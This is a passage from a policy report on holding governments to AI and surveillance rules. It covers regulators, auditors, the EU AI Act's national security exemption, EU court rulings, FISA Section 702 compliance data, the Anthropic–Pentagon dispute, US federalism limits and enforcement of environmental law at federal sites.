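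Reprimands work by embarrassing the recipient, so someone has to notice them. Of the 41 reprimands published on the ICO's website between April 2023 and June 2024, Nottinghamshire Police's drew the fewest views, at 345, while a primary school's drew 2,790. Some had been online longer than others, so the comparison is rough. But Earnhart and Jacobson's American data on water pollution give some reason to think that formal findings can influence public managers even when little money is at stake.

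The ICO kept its public sector approach. In its *Statement on the public sector approach from the Permanent Secretary of DSIT* (2024), a senior official welcomed the results on behalf of Whitehall's leaders, whose departments had avoided most of the fines. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, told Computer Weekly that the ICO should use fines and binding enforcement notices more often because some of the practices it had reprimanded were so harmful. The ICO's *Public sector approach* (2025) now reserves fines for "egregious" cases. Its signs of such a case include illegal monitoring that causes distress, and bias from automated decisions, so a police force or welfare office could still be fined over AI.

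### Auditors and parliamentary committees

Auditors can investigate without a complaint or a victim, and can uncover information that is not public. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and performance, examined nine algorithms that public bodies used and found that six fell short of basic requirements. Two years later it asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, of which only about 5% were in the government's public register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not assessed the risks.

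An audit office can demand files and publish what it finds, but it usually cannot order anyone to stop, so it depends on parliament to act on its reports. The ICO also relies on parliament. In *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025), Edwards wrote that involving parliamentary committees or senior officials often achieves more than a fine.

The Dutch benefits scandal supports this view. The tax administration had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded ruinous repayments. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public, and its report of December 2020, titled "Unprecedented Injustice", led the whole cabinet to resign the next month. The data protection authority issued its first fine almost a year later. But the committee came years after parents first complained, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed in office after the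 next election. A committee is weaker where the government's majority can block an inquiry or limit its questions. In the United States, inspectors general do similar work from inside each agency.

### How a reluctant government closes these routes

National law largely decides who may sue. Courts normally hear anyone who claims that the state has impaired one of their rights or who has a stake in the matter, according to the European Commission's study of environmental lawsuits. Mass surveillance affects everyone a little, which makes it hard for any one person to show a stake. South Wales Police did not dispute that its cameras had captured Bridges. If it had, he could have been required to prove it, even though the software deleted unmatched faces almost at once and the proof would have been gone. Allowing organisations to sue on behalf of the public, as in the SyRI case, solves this problem.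 A government that dislikes such lawsuits can narrow the right to sue or stop paying legal aid.

People also have to know that a system exists to challenge it. French campaigners learned how the family benefits agency scored claimants for fraud checks only after they used access-to-documents law to obtain old versions of the code. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. A government could prevent a case like that by treating the code as confidential. The AI Act already keeps police and border systems out of the public part of its register.

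Governments can put pressure on judges too. After a Hungarian judge referred questions to the Court of Justice in 2019, Hungary's supreme court declared the reference unlawful, and the judge faced disciplinary proceedings. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that EU law forbids both. Parliaments can also abolish the remedy itself, as Britain's did when the country left the EU and ended the right to Francovich damages for later breaches.

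A regulator is easier to remove than a judge. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority at the start of 2012, cutting short the commissioner's six-year term. The EU Court of Justice ruled in April 2014, months before the term would have ended, that this had violated the independence that EU law requires. Most governments can weaken a regulator without going so far, by leaving a post vacant or holding an authority's budget steady while its duties grow. The new AI authorities have no history of adequate funding to point to. Such neglect would be easier to see if parliament voted on an authority's budget separately.

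The Commission would notice such damage sooner if it looked beyond its own cases. In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, Drake and Bosangit suggest monitoring how people use every means of redress, including national ones. If nobody in a country challenges a police or welfare algorithm, the authorities may be behaving well, or residents may lack the information or the right to sue.

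## Security agencies and the national security exemption

People rarely learn that an intelligence service is watching them, so few complain to a regulator or go to court. The EU's AI Act would not help most of them anyway, because it exempts AI that governments use for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments are also more likely to hide these systems than any others, and less willing to give them up.

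### What the exemption covers

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act repeats this principle and also excludes AI systems from the Act to the extent that organisations sell, deploy or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so it covers both an intelligence service and a company that runs surveillance software for it.

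The Commission's 2021 draft exempted only military systems, and governments in the Council then added national security. ECNL (2022) complained that an early version left basic questions open, such as whether the exemption covered peacekeeping or products that a company developed on its own initiative to sell to armies. The final wording seems to cover both.

Many systems serve more than one purpose. *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains how to treat them. A recital is not binding by itself, but courts use it to interpret the law.

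| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An intelligence service uses software built only for it | No |
| Police borrow an army's drone software to watch a festival | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |
| A company sells one face-recognition product to the army and the police | Yes for the company and the police, no for the army's use |
| An intelligence service uses a commercial chatbot to analyse threats | No for that use, but the chatbot's maker still has to comply |

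Whether the exemption applies depends on what the AI is used for, whichever agency uses it. That leaves room for argument where one organisation handles both policing and national security. Ireland's police force is also its security service, and Denmark's security service is part of the police.

Counter-terrorism can count as either policing or national security. Article 5 of the AI Act restricts live face recognition by police who are trying to prevent a terrorist attack, so lawmakers evidently saw some counter-terrorism as ordinary policing. If an intelligence service used the same cameras to find the same suspects, the government could claim the exemption. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, an academic law blog, people applying the Act are likely to struggle to separate national security from public security.

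### Should security agencies be exempt?

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for the exemption. An army that registers the software it uses to find tanks in satellite images gives its enemies a chance to obtain a copy and practise fooling it. A secure register would reduce the risk, but officials in Brussels could still read it, and allies often share intelligence on condition that the recipient does not pass it on.

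Armies also need to move quickly. The AI Act requires suppliers to assess a high-risk system before selling it and again after a substantial change. A unit facing a new type of drone may need to retrain its detection software overnight. Applying this rule to armies would slow those in the EU but not Russia's, which does not follow the Act.

Governments can also argue that outsiders have no mandate to interfere, because voters can remove a government that fails to prevent an attack but not a Commission official whose rule got in the way. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act describes public international law as the better framework for regulating lethal force.

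Critics answer that the exemption leaves the most dangerous uses outside the Act. The Act places stricter rules on software that marks school exams than on software that selects bombing targets, where a mistake can kill people. Military technology also moves into civilian life. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius points out that some European companies develop military AI and also supply the police. The recital brings such a product under the Act once the police use it, but a regulator can enforce the Act only if it learns of that use.

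A government could also relabel policing as national security work. If it wanted to identify people at a banned march, as Hungary did in 2025, it could assign the work to its security service and declare the organisers a threat to the state. The regulator would then have to challenge that claim without seeing the intelligence behind it.

Secrecy justifies using inspectors with security clearance, and urgency justifies letting them check a system after its first use, but neither justifies having no rules. The argument about rivals is strong for weapons but weak for surveillance of a country's own residents, since a democracy does little to defend itself by spying on its citizens as freely as Russia does. The argument about mandates may justify keeping the Commission out, but each state could still write AI rules for its own agencies, which the Act does not require.

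The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) argues that civil rules still affect the armed forces despite the exemption, because those rules shape the market for technology that soldiers and civilians both use.

### How the Court of Justice has drawn the line

The Court of Justice has kept military activity out of EU law even where a treaty did not mention it. In the 1990s Britain shut down Jason, a small reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich that it had used to train submarine crews. The European Commission sued Britain for not sending it the information about radioactive waste disposal plans that the Euratom Treaty on nuclear energy requires.

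In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2005), the Court ruled that the Euratom Treaty does not cover military uses of nuclear energy, because forcing states to disclose information about them could compromise essential defence interests. The judges accepted that protecting the public from radiation was vital and suggested that lawmakers could use other EU powers to do so. An accident at a military AI laboratory would raise the same problem, because it could harm civilians even though the EU AI Act does not cover the laboratory.

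The Court has been stricter when a government uses private companies. British intelligence agencies had collected phone and internet records in bulk from telecoms companies under a 1984 law. The campaign group Privacy International challenged this, and Britain replied that national security was outside EU law. In *Privacy International* (2020) the Court held that a security purpose alone does not exempt a measure from EU law. The 1984 law required companies to process their customers' data, which EU privacy law regulates. EU privacy law therefore forbade an order to hand over everyone's records indiscriminately.

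The Court added that when a state intercepts communications itself, without placing duties on companies, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights govern the interception instead.

In the third ruling, from April 2020, the Court held that a state has to show that it needs a security exception and cannot simply declare one. The case arose from a 2015 agreement among EU governments to relocate asylum seekers from Italy and Greece. Poland and Hungary took none under the scheme, and the Czech Republic took 12. Poland and Hungary argued that they were responsible for their own internal security, which the Court rejected because they still had to show that they needed an exception. The scheme already let governments refuse a particular person whom they had good reason to think dangerous. It had expired in 2017, so the ruling did not lead to any relocations.

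In 2021 the Court similarly ruled that EU limits on working time can cover a Slovenian soldier's routine guard duty, though not military operations. It based the distinction on the type of activity rather than on the soldier's military status.

These rulings suggest that a government could not keep a police system out of the AI Act merely by calling it a security system. But the Court has not yet interpreted Article 2(3), which is worded more broadly than the privacy law in the British case and exempts the company as well as the agency. Verfassungsblog's analysis raises the possibility that a later ruling will bring the Act into line with the older cases. Until then, if an intelligence service orders a chatbot company to hand over all its users' conversations, the company would do better to rely on EU privacy law than on the AI Act.

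National courts and the European Court of Human Rights can still review security agencies that are exempt from EU law. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect fundamental rights even when it spies on foreigners abroad. Parliament then created an independent council to approve and review much of that surveillance. A year later the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's former system of bulk interception had breached the right to private life, partly because no independent body had approved the warrants.

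### Data retention laws after the states lost

Governments' response to the Court of Justice's data retention rulings is the best European evidence on whether security services and police give up a tool when a court tells them to. A 2006 EU directive made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The Court struck it down in April 2014, less than a year after fining Sweden €3 million for implementing it late. In December 2016 it ruled that member states could not keep similar national laws that made companies store everyone's records to fight crime.

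Privacy International examined 21 member states in 2017 and concluded that none had brought its law into compliance. Some laws have changed since, often after many years.

| State | What happened |
|---|---|
| Austria | The Constitutional Court annulled the national law in June 2014 |
| Sweden | A narrower law took effect in October 2019 |
| Belgium | The Constitutional Court annulled laws in 2015 and 2021, and parliament passed a new one each time |
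| Denmark | The justice minister admitted in 2017 that the rules broke EU law, but parliament replaced them only in 2022 |
| France | The highest administrative court upheld general retention on national security grounds in 2021 |
| Ireland | A 2022 law lets a judge order general retention for national security |

Denmark has the fewest infringement cases in the EU, yet it knowingly kept an unlawful surveillance rule for about five years. Good general compliance is therefore weak evidence of how a state will treat a rule that constrains its police. The enforcement view predicted this difference, since the Danish police valued the surveillance records and nobody punished the delay.

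The Court also let governments keep most of their retention powers. In October 2020, on the same day as *Privacy International*, it ruled that a state facing a serious threat to national security may order general retention of records for a limited time, if the threat is genuine and a court or independent body can review the order. Denmark, France and Ireland adopted rules based on this exception, which changed the justification for storing everyone's records from fighting crime to protecting national security. France's prime minister began issuing one-year orders in 2021 and then renewed them.

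In 2022 the Court tried to limit this by ruling that states may not treat serious crime as a threat to national security, or let police investigate crime using records kept for national security. But the companies still hold the records, so the limit depends on who gets access to them. This is direct evidence, relevant to AI, that governments will reclassify a contested power as a national security measure when that is the only lawful basis left.

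No infringement case against a state that kept its retention law has reached the Court. The changes came from domestic courts, individual lawsuits and questions that national judges referred to the Court.

### Surveillance under a secret American court

The United States has published far more than any EU state about how often an intelligence programme breaks its own rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

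The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approves the FBI's search procedures each year. An FBI search must aim to find foreign intelligence, be tailored to that aim, and rest on specific facts. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes the court's 2018 finding that repeated improper searches made the procedures unlawful. The FBI then told staff to pick a reason for each search from a drop-down list, but the abuses continued. Staff searched for information about people arrested during the 2020 protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

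Changes to the software helped more than the drop-down list had. In 2021 the FBI's systems stopped searching Section 702 data by default. Staff had to justify searches in their own words, and a lawyer had to approve large batches. A 2024 law made the main reforms permanent and required approval and a Justice Department audit for every search about an American.

| Period | Who checked | Searches that followed the rules |
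|---|---|---|
| Before the 2021–22 reforms | FBI auditors | About 82% |
| After those reforms | FBI auditors | 96% |
| 2023 | Justice Department | About 98% |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Justice Department, searches about Americans | 98.6% |
| Figure published in March 2026 | Justice Department, searches about Americans | 98.9% |

The FBI figures come from an announcement that HSToday reproduced. The FBI called the 96% rate a "14% improvement", so the earlier rate was 82% if it meant percentage points or about 84% if it meant a relative gain. The 2023 figure is from the Justice Department's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate*, and the latest is from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The rows cover different kinds of searches, so the last few changes may not be real improvements, but the fall from roughly 18 errors per 100 searches to one or two is too large to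 be explained by that difference.

The errors also became less serious. Of the 9,089 searches that auditors reviewed in the year after the 2024 law, 127 broke the rules. In 37 of these, the only fault was a typing error in the search term, and in 18 the FBI lacked enough facts to justify the search. The earlier batch of searches on campaign donors was more than twice as large as the total reviewed that year.

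The FBI also searches far less. It made 119,383 searches about Americans in 2022, roughly 57,000 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Several officials told the inspector general they worried that staff were now avoiding searches they should make. Nobody has measured how many threats, if any, the FBI has missed as a result.

### What the compliance rates leave out

The inspector general did not check any searches independently. The office relied on the Justice Department's own lawyers, who judged whether each one was lawful. Those lawyers can only judge what the systems record. In August 2024 they learned of an FBI "filtering" tool that let staff narrow results to particular people. According to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, nobody had counted, tracked or audited the searches made this way. Elizabeth Goitein, who works there, told Congress that the number of such searches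 and their error rate remain unknown (Goitein (2026)). The official counts, given in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, therefore cannot show how often the FBI searched for Americans before it began logging use of the tool.

The FBI now records those searches, according to a staff study from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The study found 98.5% compliance. But the board normally has five members and had only one when it published the study, too few for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

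On 17 March 2026 the court issued an opinion that remains secret. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, told colleagues that it described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden (2026)). The committee's leaders asked the administration to publish it within 15 days. The deadline passed in May without publication, as the campaign group Demand Progress noted in *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026). Wyden put the details in a classified letter that senators could read only in a secure office. Outsiders cannot tell whether the abuses involve the FBI searches that the figures cover.

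Freedom of information requests are slow. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued for FBI records of rule-breaking from June 2023 to August 2024. *FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026) reports that the FBI said there might be 39,650 pages and planned to release 128 in the first month. At that pace, the full release would take almost 26 years. Other agencies publish less than the FBI. A declassified report confirmed that the National Security Agency had made improper searches, but the number was blacked out, according to POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*.

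Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date to make itself reconsider the law regularly. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the court's yearly approval runs until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met, while Wyden and others demanded a warrant for searches about Americans. In mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to put the renewal in the annual defence bill. An expiry date gives lawmakers some leverage, but less than it would if surveillance stopped on the same day.

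### Rules for American security agencies' AI

Section 702 limits how agencies search their data, whatever software they use. The first broad American rules for national security uses of AI came in October 2024, when President Biden signed a national security memorandum with an accompanying framework. The framework banned certain uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or removing human control over critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, train the people who oversaw it, and list it in a yearly inventory.

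This was the closest any major government had come to an AI Act for its own military and intelligence agencies. But it was executive branch policy, so the people it protected could not sue under it. Each agency's chief AI officer could also waive many of the requirements.

The 2024 framework also depended on the next president. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and told officials to review the policies made under it. The administration's April 2025 rules for federal agencies kept safeguards for high-impact AI but did not apply them to national security systems. The 2024 framework may have kept some formal status, but the Pentagon took a different approach in its AI strategy of January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use", so that the limits would come from existing law and suppliers could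 not add their own.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use. Talks broke down in February 2026, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the military's use of Claude and bars defence contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

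Some uses that Anthropic would not accept were lawful. American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble such data into profiles of millions of people. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on human judgment in the use of force.

The Pentagon relied on two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

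That argument has some force, since an army needs to know that a supplier will not alter or withdraw a tool during an operation. But any company that updates its own models has some influence of this kind, so the reasoning could apply to many suppliers. The Pentagon could also have let the contract end and bought from someone else. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

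Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The panel's ruling still stood in mid-November.

Whoever wins, the dispute shows the weakness of relying on suppliers to limit how governments use AI. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If one company refuses a use, a government can turn to another, and the penalty on Anthropic gives other suppliers a reason not to refuse.

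### Tools that work under secrecy

The evidence is strongest for mandatory logs. The FBI's error rate fell while its systems were recording who searched for what and why, but the FBI changed so much at once that nobody can isolate the effect of logging. A log also has to cover every way of using the system, as the filtering tool showed, and someone has to check it for mislabelled entries. Auditors sampled searches that the FBI had marked as not about Americans and found that 66 of them, or 0.6%, were about Americans. One employee with outdated guidance had made 37 of the 66.

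AI systems will need stricter logs than databases do. FBI staff could once run thousands of searches from one decision, so a single mistake could be repeated across all of them. An AI agent that runs its own searches could repeat mistakes the same way. Its log should record the instruction a person gave and each search that followed, and a lawyer should approve large batches before they start.

Inspectors with security clearance can read an agency's logs, but they often depend on the agency to point out what is wrong. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner employs senior judges, who approve warrants, and inspectors, who visit the agencies. MI5, the domestic security service, still stored people's data unlawfully for years before telling the commissioner in 2019. A tribunal confirmed the breaches in 2023. Inspectors therefore need direct access to the systems, so that they can find breaches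 without waiting for the agency to report them.

Inspectors also need protection from the government they inspect. The FBI office that audits searches has consistently had more than a dozen vacant posts. Its head resigned in April 2025 after the FBI announced plans to merge the office into another division. The privacy board was down to one member by 2026. A law could set minimum staffing and fixed terms of office for inspectors, though a hostile government may still leave posts empty.

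Classified annexes let lawmakers publish a rule and keep its sensitive details secret. For example, an annex could list the AI systems that must pass a safety test without telling an enemy which ones an army owns. The evidence is discouraging when the meaning of the rule is also secret. From 2006 the American surveillance court secretly accepted that a law allowing the collection of "relevant" records covered records of nearly every phone call in the country. Edward Snowden's leak revealed this to the public in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised this collection. Secret annexes should therefore contain facts, such as names and technical thresholds, and never definitions that change what the public text allows.

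Reporting violations to a security court has led to reforms, but slowly. The court's 2018 ruling and later orders pushed the FBI to change its practices, and by 2023 the judges saw improvement. The judges learned of most violations only because the Justice Department must report them. A court reviewing AI systems would need its own technical advisers and the power to suspend a system.

Individuals rarely get to challenge security agencies in court. Agron Hasbajrami, whom the United States prosecuted for trying to support terrorism, learned only after he pleaded guilty that evidence against him came from surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A federal judge eventually ruled that searching for his messages had required a warrant, but did not suppress the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*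 (2026) sets out the legal background. Telling defendants when an AI system helped identify them would bring more such cases before judges.

Legislative committees can act faster than courts when their members agree, since they control money and legislation. But members who learn of an abuse in secret cannot easily use that knowledge to win public support, as Wyden found in June. A law could let a committee publish a summary of what it learned after a fixed period unless a judge found that publication would cause specific harm.

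Contract terms have the least evidence in their favour. They can limit a system that no statute covers, and a supplier can build some restrictions into the product. But the supplier usually cannot see what happens on a classified network, and the Pentagon has shown it will punish a company for insisting on limits. A legislature could write the same limits into the rules for buying AI. They would then bind every supplier, so an agency could not escape them by changing companies.

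## Federal governments, their states and their own agencies

The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and nearly all belong to states, counties or cities. The rules that govern the FBI's searches do not bind them. An American AI safety law would have to reach these police forces, which the Constitution shields from some federal orders. It would also have to bind federal departments, even though the officials enforcing it would work for the same president as any who broke it.

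### What Congress can demand of a state

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but Congress may not order a state to carry out federal policy. This is called the anti-commandeering rule. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), two sheriffs challenged a gun law that required local police to run background checks on handgun buyers until a federal database was ready. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, although the government argued that the work was light and temporary. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court applied the rule to prohibitions as well, holding that Congress could not forbid New Jersey to legalise sports betting because that would dictate what a state legislature may enact.

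Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to name an AI regulator and staff it adequately. Under *Printz*, Congress could not require the same of American states. The Court left open whether Congress may require states merely to supply information, so a federal register of AI used by police might be constitutional.

Congress has more freedom when it treats a state as one user of a technology among many. *Reno v. Condon* (2000) upheld a law that limited how states could disclose drivers' personal data, because the law regulated states as owners of databases and also covered private firms that resold the data. By that reasoning, Congress could require anyone, including a state agency, to test an AI system before using it to screen job applicants. A rule aimed only at police would be harder to defend, because it would apply to governments but not to private firms.

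| What a federal AI law might do | Likely result | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| Order every state to set up an AI regulator | Unconstitutional | *Printz* |
| Bar states from passing AI laws while setting no federal rule for companies | Doubtful | *Murphy* |
| Apply one testing rule to companies and state agencies alike | Constitutional | *Reno* |
| Let a state run a federal scheme or leave the job to a federal agency | Constitutional | *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) |
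| Pay states that accept AI conditions | Constitutional within limits | *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) |

The second row is doubtful because the freeze's supporters could argue that it gives companies a right to operate free of state rules. The Court accepted that argument for a law that stopped states from regulating air fares.

Much of American pollution law works as the fourth row describes. A state that wants to inspect its own factories adopts rules at least as strict as the federal ones. If a state declines or does nothing, a federal agency inspects the factories instead, a default that the AI Act lacks.

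Even where Congress can bind a state, enforcement is limited. The federal government can sue the state. Private citizens can ask a federal court to order state officials to stop violating the law, but they usually cannot win damages from a state that has not agreed to such suits.

Congress can use grants to ask states for things it cannot order. In *Dole*, the Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget. Grant conditions must be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the money. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found a condition coercive for the first time. The 2010 health law threatened states with the loss of all their funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, if they refused to expand it. The chief justice called the threat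 "a gun to the head". That funding made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget.

The Court has not said where between these two figures coercion begins. A rule that police may spend federal grants on face recognition only after testing it would be legally safe, but it might not achieve much, because most American police forces get most of their money from local taxes and could use that to buy the cameras.

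### Federal money against state AI laws

The best-known recent attempt to use grants in AI policy aimed to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the freeze as a condition on money from a federal rural broadband programme. The full Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

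President Trump revived the idea by executive order on 11 December 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig, the order gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose eligibility for the remaining broadband money. Agencies also had to consider which of their other grants could carry a similar condition. NACo's *White House signs Executive Order on state AI lawmaking*, a summary for county governments, describes that condition as not enforcing the state law in question.

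*New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) points out that the order does not itself override any state law. A state that can do without the money can keep its rules. The condition is also legally weak, because the power to attach conditions to grants belongs to Congress. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department told cities that they would get police grants only if they helped immigration officers. Several federal appeals courts ruled that Congress had not authorised this condition, although one disagreed. The administration would find it hard to argue that Congress had authorised the AI condition, since the Senate had rejected a very similar one five months before the order.

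When AI safety is enforced through funding, whoever controls the money chooses the conditions, so an administration that dislikes safety rules can use funding conditions to remove them. Congress can reduce that risk by writing the safety condition into the statute and leaving the executive little room to add others.

### Suing the United States

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the federal government unless Congress has consented. American courts took the idea from English law in the early 1800s. *Sovereign Immunity and the National Nuclear Security Administration* (Schefski, Perkins and Werner, 2001) explains that the Supreme Court requires Congress to express this consent unequivocally in the text of the law. If two readings of the text are plausible, the Court adopts the narrower one, even if a committee report supports the broader one.

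For over 40 years the US Department of Energy and its predecessors made nuclear weapons in secret with almost no environmental oversight. They left behind 1.7 trillion gallons of contaminated groundwater, and in 2001 the department expected the clean-up to cost more than $200 billion.

Congress told federal sites in the 1970s to obey state pollution rules, but the government's lawyers repeatedly found gaps in the wording. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the sites had to meet state standards but did not need state permits, which left the states unable to enforce the standards. Congress rewrote the laws to cover "all" requirements. Ohio then sought penalties of $250,000 over the Department of Energy's uranium plant at Fernald, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). The Court ruled for the department in April 1992, holding that a state could seek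 fines to force a site to obey a court order, but not to punish past breaches. It reasoned in part that the laws allowed suits against the United States as a "person", but the definition of "person" that applied to penalties left the United States out.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces pollution law against companies in court, but it cannot take federal sites to court. EPA's *Overview of the Enforcement Process for Federal Facilities* attributes this to the Justice Department's reading of the "unitary executive" theory, under which the president alone controls the executive branch and so must settle its internal disputes. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Environmental Laws at Federal Facilities* concluded that EPA was largely limited to "jawboning", or persuasion. The theory does not stop states, tribes or citizens' groups from suing.

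Congress responded to the Fernald ruling within six months by passing the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets EPA and the states fine federal sites for breaking hazardous-waste law. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 6 October 1992 against the Energy Department's advice. According to the congressional report on the act, which EPA reproduces, a single violation is enough for a fine.

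The act still leaves the government some protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of Federal, State, and local law to Federal facilities*, officials are not personally liable for civil fines for what they do on duty, though they can face criminal charges. The president can exempt a site for up to a year at a time if the paramount interest of the United States requires it, and must report each exemption to Congress.

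### What happened after states could fine federal sites

Federal compliance with hazardous-waste law improved a great deal. The share of inspected federal sites without significant violations rose from 44% in 1993 to 88% in 1998, and was about 90% in 2018, according to FedCenter's *Feds Still Improving 25 Years After Passage*, an EPA account. EPA's other published series, which measures something different, rose from 55% in 1993 to 94% in 2002, according to *Report on federal facilities environmental compliance* (Siegel, 2004).

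Congress did not consent to fines under the Clean Water Act. EarthVision Environmental News' *Federal Facilities Get Compliance Report Card* (2000) reported that federal compliance with the act fell from 94% in 1993 to 61.5% in 1998. It fell further to 52% in 2001, whereas federal compliance with the law that carried fines improved greatly.

This evidence suggests that fines work, but it has gaps. EPA began measuring only in 1993, after the act had passed, so nobody knows whether compliance was already rising. Federal sites also had 94% compliance with water law in 1993, when states were already unable to fine them for past breaches, so the lack of fines cannot by itself explain the later fall. The trade publication Inside EPA, which Siegel cites, suggested that regulators had cut back on inspections. Siegel adds that site managers struggle to get money for environmental work without a legal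 threat. Managers may therefore have moved money from water to waste once only waste carried a penalty, in which case part of the gain in waste compliance came from money taken away from water compliance.

Later figures also suggest that measures other than fines can work. EPA's *Federal Facilities FY 2022 Annual Results* reports that the rate of significant water permit violations at federal sites fell by 64% between 2018 and 2022, although EPA still could not fine these sites. EPA credits outreach and negotiated agreements, such as one with a federal fish hatchery in Arizona that had released too much phosphorus.

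The fines were small. GAO's *Federal Facilities* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 61 cases between November 1989 and October 1996 in which EPA penalised another federal agency, for a total of $16.4 million. Over half of the cases enforced clean-up agreements under the separate law that created the Superfund programme. The agencies settled 41 cases for $8.4 million, but paid only $2.4 million of it in cash. They spent the rest on environmental projects that EPA accepted in place of a fine. A naval air base at El Centro, California, negotiated for 20 months over a penalty of $258,000, then paid $100,000 and spent $283,000 on projects.

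Sums like these mean little to the Pentagon, but EPA officials told the auditors that the penalties worked because they brought bad publicity and because an agency might have to ask for special funding to pay them. A base commander who has to explain a fine to the officials who set the budget has a reason to avoid the next one. The EPA officials were defending their own programme, but Earnhart and Jacobson's finding that public water plants respond to enforcement more than private firms do is consistent with their claim. Schefski and colleagues report that the "raid" on the treasury that the Bush administration had predicted never came.

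Congress can also weaken its consent without meaning to. In 1999, after allegations of spying at the Los Alamos laboratory, it put the weapons sites under a new, semi-autonomous agency. The law required that agency to comply with environmental statutes and "substantive requirements". State attorneys general feared that a court would read those words as excluding permits and penalties. Congress's auditors disagreed, and leaders of the armed services committees said they had intended no change. But negotiators from the two chambers had added the passage to a defence bill so late that nobody could amend it, and the president could hardly veto the bill. Congress could weaken AI rules for government in the same way, since it often attaches AI provisions to defence bills.

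### The 2025 rules for federal agencies' AI

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, replaced Biden's rules on the government's use of AI. The replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually cited as M-25-21, covers all executive agencies, including formally independent ones, but not national security systems.

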